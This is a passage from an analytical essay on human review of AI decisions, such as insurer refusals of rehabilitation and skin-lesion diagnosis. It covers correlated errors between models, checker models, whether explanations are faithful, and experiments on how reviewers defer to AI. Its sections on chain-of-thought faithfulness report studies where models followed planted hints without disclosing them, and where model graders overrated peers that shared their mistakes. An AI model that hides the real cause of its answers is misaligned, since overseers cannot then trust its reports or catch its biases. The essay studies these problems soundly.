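Some advocates of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers complained of inaccurate statements about what they had done. They wrote that the result might not extend to other programs, and that N-version programming could still be useful, though less reliable than the theory predicted.

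*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. These shared failures occurred across suppliers and programming languages. Many of the programs drew the wrong kind of circle around three points.

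When Ron and colleagues had every possible group of three programs vote, average failures per million tests still fell from 387 to 131. Most of that drop seems to come from outvoting one program that had failed 10,469 times. At the 95th percentile, single programs failed 429 times and groups of three failed 419 times, so voting did little to correct the mistake that many programs shared.

### Language models that fail together

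Agreement between language models can be much weaker evidence than it looks. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that nine models together provided only about as much information as two independent votes. When all nine agreed, their answer was right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if the models had been independent.

A majority vote can do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best model answered 90.5% of questions correctly, while a vote among 15 models reached 84.3%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so they often outvoted the models that were right.

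Measuring models two at a time can also understate the risk that all of them fail at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on hard mathematics questions. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the questions, while a statistical model based on correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. The 5.2% figure is imprecise because it represents just 17 questions. Chen also found that combining models rarely beat using the single best one unless there was a strong signal about which model to trust on each question.

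Better models may not solve this. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 130 models and, like Kim and colleagues, found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They also make fewer mistakes, but a second model adds less to the first when their remaining mistakes are the same.

Human forecasters' errors seem to be less correlated than those of AI models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 between people in a crowd. This gives some reason to hope that a physician would add more than another model. But the lower range is for pairs of people, not a person and an AI, and a physician who has read only the AI's paragraph is not like an ordinary member of the crowd.

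### A second model as explainer or checker

The second company's model in variant D could either explain the refusal or check it. If it is given only the refusal and the stated reason to explain, it may simply raise the physician's *r* and *w* together. When used as a checker, it receives the whole file and produces its own assessment.

Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for how often two models are wrong together. If their error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the share of cases in which both are wrong is

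*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose the insurer's model and the checker are each wrong in 10% of cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 10 cases out of 1,000. At a correlation of 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found within model families using one of their methods, both would be wrong in 42. At 0.26, their average across families, the figure would be 33. Changing supplier would help, but a checker from the same family that made half as many errors would help slightly more, bringing the figure down to about 29 if the correlation stayed at 0.36. (These correlations come from judging true-or-false claims, so they only illustrate what might happen with insurance cases.)

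The insurer may not know how different the two models are. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement that the two models were related.

The insurer can't safely use the checker to estimate *p* either. Kim and colleagues also had models grade other models, and each grader overrated the models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. An insurer that used a stronger model to audit a weaker one would probably underestimate how often the weaker one was wrong.

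Gorbett and colleagues propose a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask two models about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If both models label both claims true, they share an error. The test misses the error if both models consistently label the false claim true and the true one false. In the stroke case, two models that had both overlooked the day-seven note would agree that the patient could not manage the therapy and reject the claim that he could, so the test would not detect their error.

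A checker that sees the relevant evidence can be very good at catching errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave five models restaurant recommendations to check against a customer's requirements and a set of reviews. Some recommendations broke one requirement, and a review always revealed it. The models caught more than 99% of these errors, even when the recommendation came with a false assurance that someone had verified that requirement.

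However, longer explanations made some checkers reject sound recommendations. In the worst case, the share of sound recommendations that a model rejected rose from 58% to 96%, so *r* fell from 0.42 to 0.04. The two Claude models in the study barely changed. Chen and colleagues therefore want auditors to separately measure a checker's ability to tell good work from bad and its general readiness to reject. We can also learn little about omissions from their study, because the decisive evidence was always on the screen.

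A checker may not need to be a different model. Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO has one model play five doctors, according to 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese article. One of the five looks for evidence against the diagnosis the others favour. In one case, GPT-5 on its own pursued nerve disorders in a patient with weak legs and bleeding gums. MAI-DxO identified his gastric bypass and low fruit intake, ordered a vitamin C test and found scurvy.

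One successful case doesn't show how much the challenger contributes, and IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) reports that much of the system's performance came from improvements in the underlying models. But it is at least plausible that a model told to look for objections finds some it would otherwise miss. The physician in variant D would benefit from seeing those objections. If she just adopted the checker's verdict, her *r* and *w* would be the same as the checker's, and her signature would add nothing to that verdict.

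### When the AI is better than its reviewer

MAI-DxO also illustrates a more basic difficulty, that an independent reviewer can make the results worse. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports a study in which MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

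When a reviewer makes the final decision on a yes-or-no question, the final error rate is her own. Review improves on the AI only if her final decisions are right more often than the AI's recommendations.

The physician who is wrong in one case out of five, independently of the AI, approves 720 sound refusals and 20 unsound ones out of the 1,000. Only 2.7% of the refusals she approves are wrong, so her approval is more informative than that of any reviewer in the table. But she also overturns 180 sound refusals, so total errors double from 100 to 200.

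The harm could be much greater in the hard diagnostic cases. Suppose a physician replaced every AI diagnosis with her own, and her errors were independent of the AI's. In 100 cases, she would correct about six of the AI's 17 mistakes and replace about 53 of its 83 correct diagnoses with wrong ones. To do more good than harm, she would have to be selective about which diagnoses she overrode. The example is extreme, since no sensible physician would override every diagnosis. The study also compared physicians with the AI rather than asking them to review its answers.

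The gap might be smaller with other reviewers. According to IT之家, specialists or teams usually handle such cases, and the study did not include them. The cases were also simulated, so they did not establish what would happen to patients, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes. Still, the gap between 36% and 83% is large, and it would be unwise to design a review procedure that assumes the human is usually the better judge.

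One way to reduce errors is to treat a disagreement as a reason for a second review, not as the final decision. The physician who is wrong in one case out of five disagrees with the AI about 260 of the 1,000 refusals. The AI is wrong in 80 of those, or 31%, compared with 2.7% of the refusals she approves. If a better-informed second reviewer settled all 260 correctly, only the 20 errors she had approved would remain. That is the best case, and it requires examining about a quarter of the files twice, but it uses her independence without letting her less accurate judgement settle the disagreements.

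How much harm her overrides do also depends on why she disagrees. If she has the same facts as a more accurate AI and weighs them differently, she is probably wrong. But if she knows something about this patient that the AI's reasoning doesn't account for, such as what the day-seven note says, the AI's average accuracy is a poor reason to defer to it. In variant A, the physician never has such information, so she can override the AI only by weighing its facts differently, which is when a more accurate AI is most likely to be right.

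## Faithful and plausible explanations

The physician in variant A cannot show that the AI weighed the facts badly unless she knows how it weighed them. She reads in the paragraph that the patient tolerates only short therapy sessions, and that may be why the system recommended refusal. But she would read the same paragraph if the system scored everyone over 70 as a poor candidate for rehabilitation and the language model, asked to justify a refusal, picked out the most persuasive sentence in the file.

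The paragraph is faithful in the first case and only plausible in the second. Plausibility depends partly on the reader. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that technical vocabulary may convince a layperson while a doctor notices the flawed reasoning. Faithfulness depends on what happened inside the system, so the physician can't establish it by reading the paragraph more carefully.

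### How an explanation can fit the output but miss the cause

One common way to explain a complicated model is to imitate it with a simpler one. As *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) describes, the predictions come from a "black box", a system whose calculations are too complex for people to follow. A second algorithm then uses those predictions, not the original data, to find a simpler function with similar outputs. Often this function only has to match the black box on cases close to the one being explained. LIME, a widely used tool, makes many small changes to an input, records the black box's outputs, and fits a simple model to them.

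Suppose an insurer's system refuses rehabilitation to every patient over 70 and to nobody else. A model built to imitate the system has data on each patient's stamina but not on age. Of 100 patients, 90 are either over 70 and unable to manage an hour of therapy, or younger and able to manage it. The rule "refuse anyone who can't manage an hour of therapy" therefore reproduces 90 of the 100 recommendations. A physician would probably find the rule sensible, but the system actually decides by age.

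Heat maps come from measurements of the system itself, which makes them seem safer. Occlusion blurs one patch of the image at a time and records how far the system's score drops. Grad-CAM produces a coarse map from the score's sensitivity to features in a late layer of the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed testing such methods by replacing everything a network had learned with random numbers and seeing whether the map changed. Some methods failed because their maps did not depend on what the network had learned, according to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued in response that the result depends on the images and the task, and one of the methods that had failed passed a modified test. The paper did not dispute that a map unaffected by the model is useless for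 explaining it.

Even a heat map that responds to the model can mislead a doctor who judges it by whether it highlights the right spot. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a network to tell three types of brain tumour apart, then trained a second version to also keep its heat maps consistent when the image was flipped or cropped. The hottest point of the map fell inside the tumour in 36% of scans, up from 27%, so the new maps would look better to a radiologist. But on three tests of whether the highlighted regions drove the output, the new version did better on one and worse on another, and the third showed no difference.

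This dataset also gave reason for suspicion, because earlier research had shown that cues outside the tumour can reveal its type. For pituitary tumours, both versions were right more than 94% of the time, although the hottest point fell on the tumour in fewer than 13% of scans. Akter and colleagues don't conclude that the network relied on those cues, and they tested only one dataset and one kind of network.

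The opposite mistake is to blame the map for the classifier's behavior. In *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, Jaheen (2026) studied 1,345 mammogram images containing cancers. The hottest point of the Grad-CAM map hit the cancer in 44% of images of dense breasts and 58% of the others. Much of the gap came from differences in the kinds of lesion. But the classifiers also relied less on the lesion in dense breasts, as shown by the smaller change in their scores when Jaheen filled it in with surrounding tissue. So a map that misses the cancer may accurately show that the classifier is relying on other parts of the image, and a doctor who dismissed the map as faulty would then miss a useful warning.

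A language model's written reasons are harder to link to anything measurable. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that when a model explains an answer it has already given, the explanation comes from a separate computation that starts from the answer. That computation may use the information that produced the answer, but nothing guarantees that it does.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They presented GPT-5.2 with a dilemma in which a vehicle would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue straight, explaining that because the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, the model chose to swerve into the four men.

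The principle fits the first answer, and anyone who saw only that answer would have no reason to doubt it. But a model following the principle would have continued straight both times. Each model answered each version only once, so chance may have played a part, though Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

### "Ersatz understanding" and its defenders

Babic and colleagues conclude in *Science* that after-the-fact explanations of medical AI give doctors only "ersatz understanding". Such an explanation need not state the actual reasons for a prediction, or anything causally related to them. A doctor who reads it therefore understands the system no better, but she believes she understands it better and may become overconfident. Altering a few pixels in an image can also produce a very different explanation. When something goes wrong, the explanation can lead investigators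 to look in the wrong place.

They would rather have regulators evaluate how a system performs when people use it, preferably in clinical trials, since doctors already prescribe approved drugs without knowing how the trials were designed. For systems that ration something scarce, such as dialysis machines, they instead favour an interpretable model, whose rules are open from the start, even if it is less accurate. An insurer's decision about who gets rehabilitation looks closer to rationing dialysis than to making a diagnosis, so their argument would seem to favour an interpretable model there too.

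Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that post-hoc explanations don't copy the system's reasoning but argue that they still have value. Human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements either, and scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false. In their view, an explanation can give a doctor functional understanding, which includes the ability to predict how the output would change if the input changed. They also cite a study in which radiologists working with an AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when they saw heat maps.

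The comparison with human experts seems weaker than the point about prediction. A doctor can learn a colleague's habits over years and question her about a doubtful case, and the fact that people also rationalise is hardly a reason to trust a rationalisation. But an explanation that is wrong about the mechanism can still provide functional understanding, which is a real benefit. For example, the stamina rule correctly predicts what the insurer's system will do for 90 out of 100 patients.

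The stamina rule fails for all of the other ten, who include every patient the age rule treats worst, such as a vigorous 75-year-old. If the physician used the stamina rule to decide which files needed a closer look, she would expect the system to approve him. An explanation that is right about most cases can still be least useful for finding the system's worst mistakes.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Babic and colleagues also recommend letting users see how the output changes when they vary the input, which gives functional understanding without an explanation. The two sides still disagree about how well explanations predict behaviour in practice, which researchers can measure.

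### Testing a language model's stated reasons

Most tests of faithfulness plant a cause for the model's answer and check whether the model mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the early work. In 2023, Turpin and co-authors added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted, but their step-by-step reasoning didn't mention why. In the same year, Lanham and co-authors cut reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. The effect on the answer varied a lot by task.

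Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* applied the planting method to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. The researchers added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a reviewer shouldn't take length as a sign of faithfulness.

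Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer, and another language model judged whether the chain of thought had acknowledged the hint. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. It was 79.4% for hints that supposedly came from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% for hints that the model had chosen that answer before.

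These percentages are less certain than they look. Classifying the same cases differently raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, nearly double its score in Anthropic's, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit.

Young reports one result with less confidence because it rests on keyword matching, but it may be the most important one for human review. About 87.5% of chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with about 28.6% of final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its final answers. A reviewer usually reads the final answer. If the physician's paragraph is that final answer, the real reason may appear in the chain of thought, which she never sees.

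How often a model discloses an influence also depends on how the influence reaches it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Rajani, 2026) tested 15 models with cues about what a user would prefer to hear. All were less likely to disclose that they were tailoring the answer when the cue came from a software tool instead of the user's message, and when it was implicit in raw material instead of stated outright. An insurer's model probably receives much of a patient's file as raw documents from a tool.

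Newer models still give unfaithful explanations. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, found that eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, often followed simple hints without disclosing them, but mostly disclosed or ignored hints that took calculation to use. This is encouraging for catching elaborate schemes, but less so for catching a crude bias against older patients, which takes no calculation.

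A planted hint is an artificial cause, and refusing a claim is different from answering an exam question. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tests a situation closer to a refusal letter. Small open models chose among several candidates, each with a short profile, and gave something missing from a rejected candidate's profile as the reason for the rejection. Rastogi then added the missing fact and asked again. If the stated reason had affected the choice, the model should have become more likely to choose that candidate.

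In one group of three models, adding the missing fact changed choices more than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but a second group of three showed no clear effect. An irrelevant sentence also changed the choice more often when it was added to the profile the model had criticised than to one it hadn't mentioned. About 32% of the specific complaints were false because the profile did contain the supposedly missing fact. A reviewer could catch these errors by checking the record, without knowing how the model worked.

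Mayne and colleagues make the best case for optimism. They gave 18 models short descriptions of cases, such as a patient who might have heart disease, and collected each model's answer and explanation. Other models then had to predict what the first model would answer about a similar case, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

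(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score would be 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, actual scores ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations contained some information about how it decided. But about 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

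Mayne and colleagues also swapped in explanations written by different models that had given the same answer. These did 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points worse than the model's own, which they take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the outside models' explanations still provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. Apparently, what helped the predictors most was a good guess at why anyone would give that answer. For variant D, this suggests that the second company's model might explain the refusal almost as well as the first company's could, and that the physician would learn little from either explanation that a shrewd outsider couldn't have inferred.

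A more direct approach is to ignore the explanation and experiment on the model. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that finds odd behaviour, edits the prompt and runs the model again. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of numbers a short piece of code would produce in 26 out of 30 attempts. The system found that the names of the code's two parameters, "max" and "min", had caused the error. When it renamed them "a" and "b", leaving the calculation unchanged, the error appeared only once in 30 attempts.

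Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether three tools that read a model's internal activity helped another AI predict the results of such edits. None improved on the predictions it made from the conversation alone. For now, looking inside the model doesn't seem to be a reliable substitute for rerunning it.

None of these tests alone settles whether an explanation is faithful. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so each test relies on a different proxy, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that conclusions vary across tasks and models. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that language models may change their answers because of a missing comma, which makes the effect of an edit hard to interpret. Repeating each version many times, as Karvonen and colleagues did, helps with random variation but not with that kind of sensitivity.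 Still, the tests all support the modest conclusion that stated reasons carry some information about what drove the answer but often leave out something important.

### Reviewing the system's basis and reviewing the case

How much this matters depends on what the physician is supposed to check. If she is reviewing the system's basis for the refusal, to use the wording of the US test for medical software, she needs a faithful explanation, because with a merely plausible one she would be approving reasoning the system never followed. If she only has to decide whether refusing this patient is right, a sound argument she can verify against the record may be enough, whatever its source.

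Hatherley and colleagues illustrate the difference with a manager who rejects an improvement to the company's systems. He says there is no budget, but his real reason is worry about his own role. If there is no budget, the rejection is justified. However, his stated reason is a poor guide to what he will do next, because he would still say no if money became available.

A hospital could run into the same problem with an insurer. Suppose the explanation for a refusal cites poor stamina, but the system's recommendation was actually based on the patient's age. The hospital sends new evidence of longer therapy sessions, and the system reassesses the claim but still recommends refusal. The physician may have been right to approve the first refusal on the evidence she had, but the explanation led the hospital to address a factor that made no difference.

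This also helps reconcile two claims by Herrewijnen and colleagues that seem to conflict. They want people to treat a model's explanations as arguments to evaluate, not as accounts of its reasoning, but they also write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Both claims can be true if they apply to different actions. The physician can safely approve a refusal once she has verified the argument for it, but she can't safely use that argument to predict how the system will treat the next patient.

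A reviewer who looks only at the individual case can miss that a recommendation was made for a bad reason, especially when the decision is close. Suppose a system assesses 100 borderline patients for whom a reasonable physician could either approve or refuse rehabilitation. Half are over 70, and the two halves are otherwise alike. The system refuses 40 of the older patients and 10 of the younger ones, and gives a true and medically sound argument for each refusal. A conscientious physician could read all 50 files in full and uphold every refusal, yet about 30 of the older patients would have received care if they had been younger. GPT-5.2's dilemma had the same structure, since either choice was defensible on its own and only the comparison revealed the bias.

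A reviewer who checks only the basis for a recommendation can miss a wrong decision. The paragraph in variant A could be fully faithful, since the system did rely on the day-three note, and a therapist's observation is a legitimate basis. The physician could find nothing wrong with that basis and still approve a mistaken refusal. A better explanation of the system's reasoning would not help her, because the day-seven note played no part in it.

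A physician who reviews the basis for a decision can also end up rejecting a correct one. If the system refused an exhausted 80-year-old because of his age, its basis was bad, but he may still be unable to do the therapy. Overriding the refusal only because its basis was bad could send him to a programme he can't complete. The physician should look at the case afresh, and somebody should fix the system.

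A faithful explanation is also no use to a reviewer who can't understand it. In *Beyond Accuracy, SHAP, and Anchors*, Abba Omar, Nahar and colleagues (2025) had 124 students on a graduate software course design explanations for a tool that screens for eye disease. The students had to follow written policy requirements and knew that nurses and patients might use the tool. The researchers judged most of the explanations largely incomprehensible to non-technical readers, and more detailed requirements didn't generally improve them.

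The physician can't easily check whether an explanation is faithful, because she sees only one output for each patient. The insurer could check much more effectively. It could change only the stroke patient's age, from 71 to 61, and run the system thirty times on each version. It could also remove the day-three note and see whether the refusal disappears. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a complete investigation, with 5 to 15 such experiments, at one or two dollars. These experiments would only find causes that somebody thought to vary, but they would reveal an age bias that a physician would probably miss by reading one case at a time, however carefully.

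## How reviewers behave when the AI explains itself

An insurer can find out how its AI system behaves by rerunning it with small changes, but it needs experiments on people to find out how its physicians behave. In a typical experiment, researchers show reviewers a set of recommendations, including some that the researchers know are wrong. They vary what comes with each recommendation and count how many right and wrong ones the reviewers accept.

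The best way to measure how an explanation affects reviewers is to compare a recommendation that has an explanation with the same recommendation without one. Comparing an explained recommendation with no AI mixes the effect of the explanation with the effect of the recommendation, because a reviewer can benefit from a good recommendation while ignoring the explanation.

### Screening projects at MIT Solve

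MIT Solve runs yearly competitions that fund projects with a social purpose. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in the first round of MIT Solve's 2024 health equity competition. The 228 screeners were 72 experts, who worked for MIT Solve, sponsored it or reviewed for it, and 156 people from its wider community. They decided which of 48 entries were good enough for the next round, using a rubric that mixed questions of fact with questions of opinion.

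Lane and colleagues compared three conditions: screeners saw only the entry, the entry with GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail it, or the entry with both the recommendation and written reasons for it. They randomly assigned each screener to two of the three conditions. They warn that GPT-4's reasons were plausible but not faithful explanations.

The newest analysis of the experiment, from 2026, found that the AI's recommendations improved screeners' decisions only when given without explanations. According to *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), a review of research on AI in product development, the written explanations made screeners more likely to follow the AI, especially when it recommended rejection, but did not help them tell its good recommendations from its bad ones. Screeners who received explanations paid less attention to the entries and were less likely to override the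 AI when doing so would have improved the decision. The effect was strongest for borderline entries, where a human opinion should be most useful.

The technology company Okoone reports in *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* that the researchers judged the decisions against the opinions of a panel of four human experts. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that the written reasons substantially increased the number of entries that screeners rejected but the panel would have advanced. In the arithmetic of approval, the reasons raised *w* for recommendations to reject.

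Most of the AI's influence came from the recommendation itself. Okoone reports that screeners agreed with the AI roughly 75% of the time whether or not it gave reasons, compared with 54% for screeners who never saw its recommendation. The reasons seem to have affected which recommendations screeners followed more than how many they followed.

The stronger effect on rejections is worrying when a physician is reviewing refusals. The researchers connect it to negativity bias, the tendency to weigh negative information more heavily than positive. Rejecting an entry also doesn't commit anyone to spending money, so it can feel safe, and a fluent explanation gives the reviewer a ready justification. Refusing rehabilitation may feel safe to an insurer's staff for the same reason, although it isn't safe for the patient.

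The panel's opinion is a reasonable benchmark, but it does not establish which projects deserved to advance. If the panel was too generous, some of the rejections counted as wrong were correct. GPT-4 is also an old model. A newer one would probably make fewer wrong recommendations, but it might write more convincing reasons for those it did make.

### How the finding changed between drafts

Earlier drafts reached different conclusions using the same screeners and entries. The 2024 draft reported that screeners with AI help were nine percentage points more likely to reject an entry. Adding explanations made no significant difference when the AI applied objective criteria, but for subjective criteria, screeners followed explained recommendations 12 percentage points more often than unexplained ones.

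The reasons looked more useful in that draft's data on screeners' mouse clicks. When the AI recommended failing an entry on objective grounds, screeners who engaged more deeply with its advice overrode it more often, especially if they had seen reasons. The researchers interpreted this as closer scrutiny.

The next version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), emphasised the quality of the decisions. It analysed 3,002 screening decisions and found that screeners made better decisions with AI recommendations than without them, whether or not the AI explained its recommendations. Screeners followed explained recommendations more often than unexplained ones, but did not make better decisions with them. They were more likely to follow a recommendation when the reasons given were persuasive and consistent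 across the criteria, so they may have taken coherence as a sign of correctness.

In the 2026 version, only the bare recommendations beat unaided screening. The experiment had not changed, so the difference from the 2025 version must come from how the researchers analysed it. We should therefore be less confident that explained recommendations are no better than no AI at all. The safer conclusion is that explanations did not improve on bare recommendations, since both versions found this. That finding counts against the assumption that adding an explanation makes human review better.

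The mouse data are compatible with the later results, since the AI's reasons may lead most people to look less closely while the few who look closely find something to disagree with. Disagreement may also lead to the clicks rather than the reverse, because a screener who already doubts the AI has a motive to look for evidence against it.

### Lay people judging skin images

The MIT Solve screeners' task had no certain right answers, but researchers can test skin disease diagnosis using images with a known diagnosis. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested both lay people and doctors on such images in *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*. *Nature Medicine* published the study on August 4, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

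The preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), gives the details. In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training each looked at 12 images and decided whether each showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of the images and wrong about two. Everyone saw its prediction, but in one of four formats:

- the prediction with the AI's confidence
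- a heat map of the regions that contributed to the prediction
- similar images with the same diagnosis
- a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

The participants were right 69.7% of the time unaided and 75.8% of the time with the AI. The table shows how much each format changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

| Format | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
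|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The formats that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. We would expect this if the explanations made people follow the AI more without making them better at judging it. Overall accuracy did not differ statistically significantly between formats, but the written explanation did significantly more harm than the bare prediction when the AI was wrong.

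Compared with the bare prediction, the written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. Because the AI was usually right, average accuracy still rose. If people kept reacting the same way, the explanation would raise average accuracy as long as the AI was wrong in fewer than about 42% of cases. It would therefore suit a hospital that cared only about average accuracy, but not one that relied on people to catch the AI's mistakes. The mildly persuaded reviewer of refusals had the same problem, making fewer errors in total but missing more of the AI's errors.

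The explanations misled people. Xu and colleagues found that they rarely described features that weren't in the image but often cited ambiguous ones. In one case, the AI mistook a harmless but unusual mole for melanoma. Its explanation pointed out that the mole's two halves didn't match, a standard warning sign. A reader who checked the image would see some asymmetry and might feel reassured that the AI was right, without knowing how much asymmetry a harmless mole can have.

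Participants were also poor at recognising weak explanations. According to Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, they trusted written explanations even when dermatologists had rated them low in quality, and found vague or generic ones more convincing. The researchers acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone, so more tentative explanations might have done less harm.

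### Physicians and wrong advice

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had to name the disease in each image, giving up to three possible diagnoses, a much harder task than telling melanoma from a mole. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and the AI's help raised that by 21.5 percentage points. The prediction alone helped most, adding about 26 points. The written explanation added about 18, but the difference was not statistically significant.

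When the AI was wrong, its advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy in any format. The researchers conclude that physicians relied on their own training. Xu told Zewe that clinicians catch bad explanations because they check the AI against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while non-experts may use the same explanations to form their initial opinion.

The physicians may look resistant to the AI's mistakes only because they had less accuracy to lose. The lay participants started at about 70%, while the physicians could lose at most 11 or 12 points if they were about as accurate on the images the AI got wrong as they were overall. A physician who could not identify a rash and adopted the AI's wrong answer would have been wrong both before and after seeing it. Her accuracy would not change, so she would look as resistant as a colleague who had recognised the mistake.

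Xu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of expertise from that of task difficulty by giving 320 medical students the same images as the physicians. The students relied on the AI more. The share of participants who were deferential, meaning they were never right when the AI was wrong, was about seven percentage points higher among students than among physicians.

This measure also counts some physicians as deferential when they simply didn't know the answer. Each physician saw only two or three images that the AI got wrong. A physician who ignored the AI completely and got about 11.5% of such images right would miss both of two images 78% of the time and be counted as deferential. Deferential participants were also found to be worse at the task to begin with, but part of that difference comes from the definition, since weaker participants are more likely to miss those images for reasons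 unrelated to the AI.

The comparison with students still makes it plausible that expertise helps, but it is weaker evidence than the headline result suggests. Xu and colleagues also discuss an earlier experiment by Groh and co-authors, in which primary care physicians used one of two AIs, which were right 84% and 47% of the time. The gap in the physicians' accuracy between light and dark skin narrowed with the more accurate AI and widened with the less accurate one. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians may adopt a less accurate AI's wrong predictions, especially in difficult cases.

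One benefit of the written explanations was that physicians' confidence was a better guide to whether they were right. The correlation was 0.49 with the explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI. This could be valuable because a reviewer who knows when she is unsure can ask for more records or a second opinion.

### Judging before or after the AI

Xu and colleagues also varied the order in which people saw the AI's advice. Some participants gave their own diagnosis, then saw the AI's and could change their answer. Others saw the AI's diagnosis from the start, then reconsidered the case with the AI's output hidden. Both groups judged every image twice, so neither had the advantage of an extra attempt.

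The order made almost no difference to final accuracy. Accuracy differed by about half a percentage point between the two groups of lay people and by about two points between the two groups of physicians. Neither difference was statistically significant.

But people who saw the AI first were more often deferential. Among lay people, the share of deferential participants was 8.4 percentage points higher on average, though the difference was not significant once the researchers controlled for other factors. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, for those who saw written explanations. According to the preprint's abstract, showing the AI first also led to worse outcomes in both groups when the AI was wrong.

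These results can be consistent because the AI was right about 80% of the time. Deferring to it more often can leave people's average accuracy unchanged, even if it makes them much less likely to notice the AI's mistakes.

Judging a case before seeing the AI does not guarantee that people will stick to their judgement, either. The losses in the table of lay results are changes from these initial judgements. Some participants had correctly identified a mole or a melanoma, then changed their minds after reading a wrong explanation. This resembles strong automation bias, where a person follows the system despite contrary evidence, although a lay person may reasonably think the AI knows more about moles than she does.

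Recording the reviewer's judgement before she sees the AI's recommendation at least shows whether she later changed her mind. If the physician in variant C writes "approve the stay" and then signs the refusal, the insurer can ask what convinced her. If she saw the recommendation first, nobody else can tell whether she would have reached the same conclusion without it, and she may not know herself.

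### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

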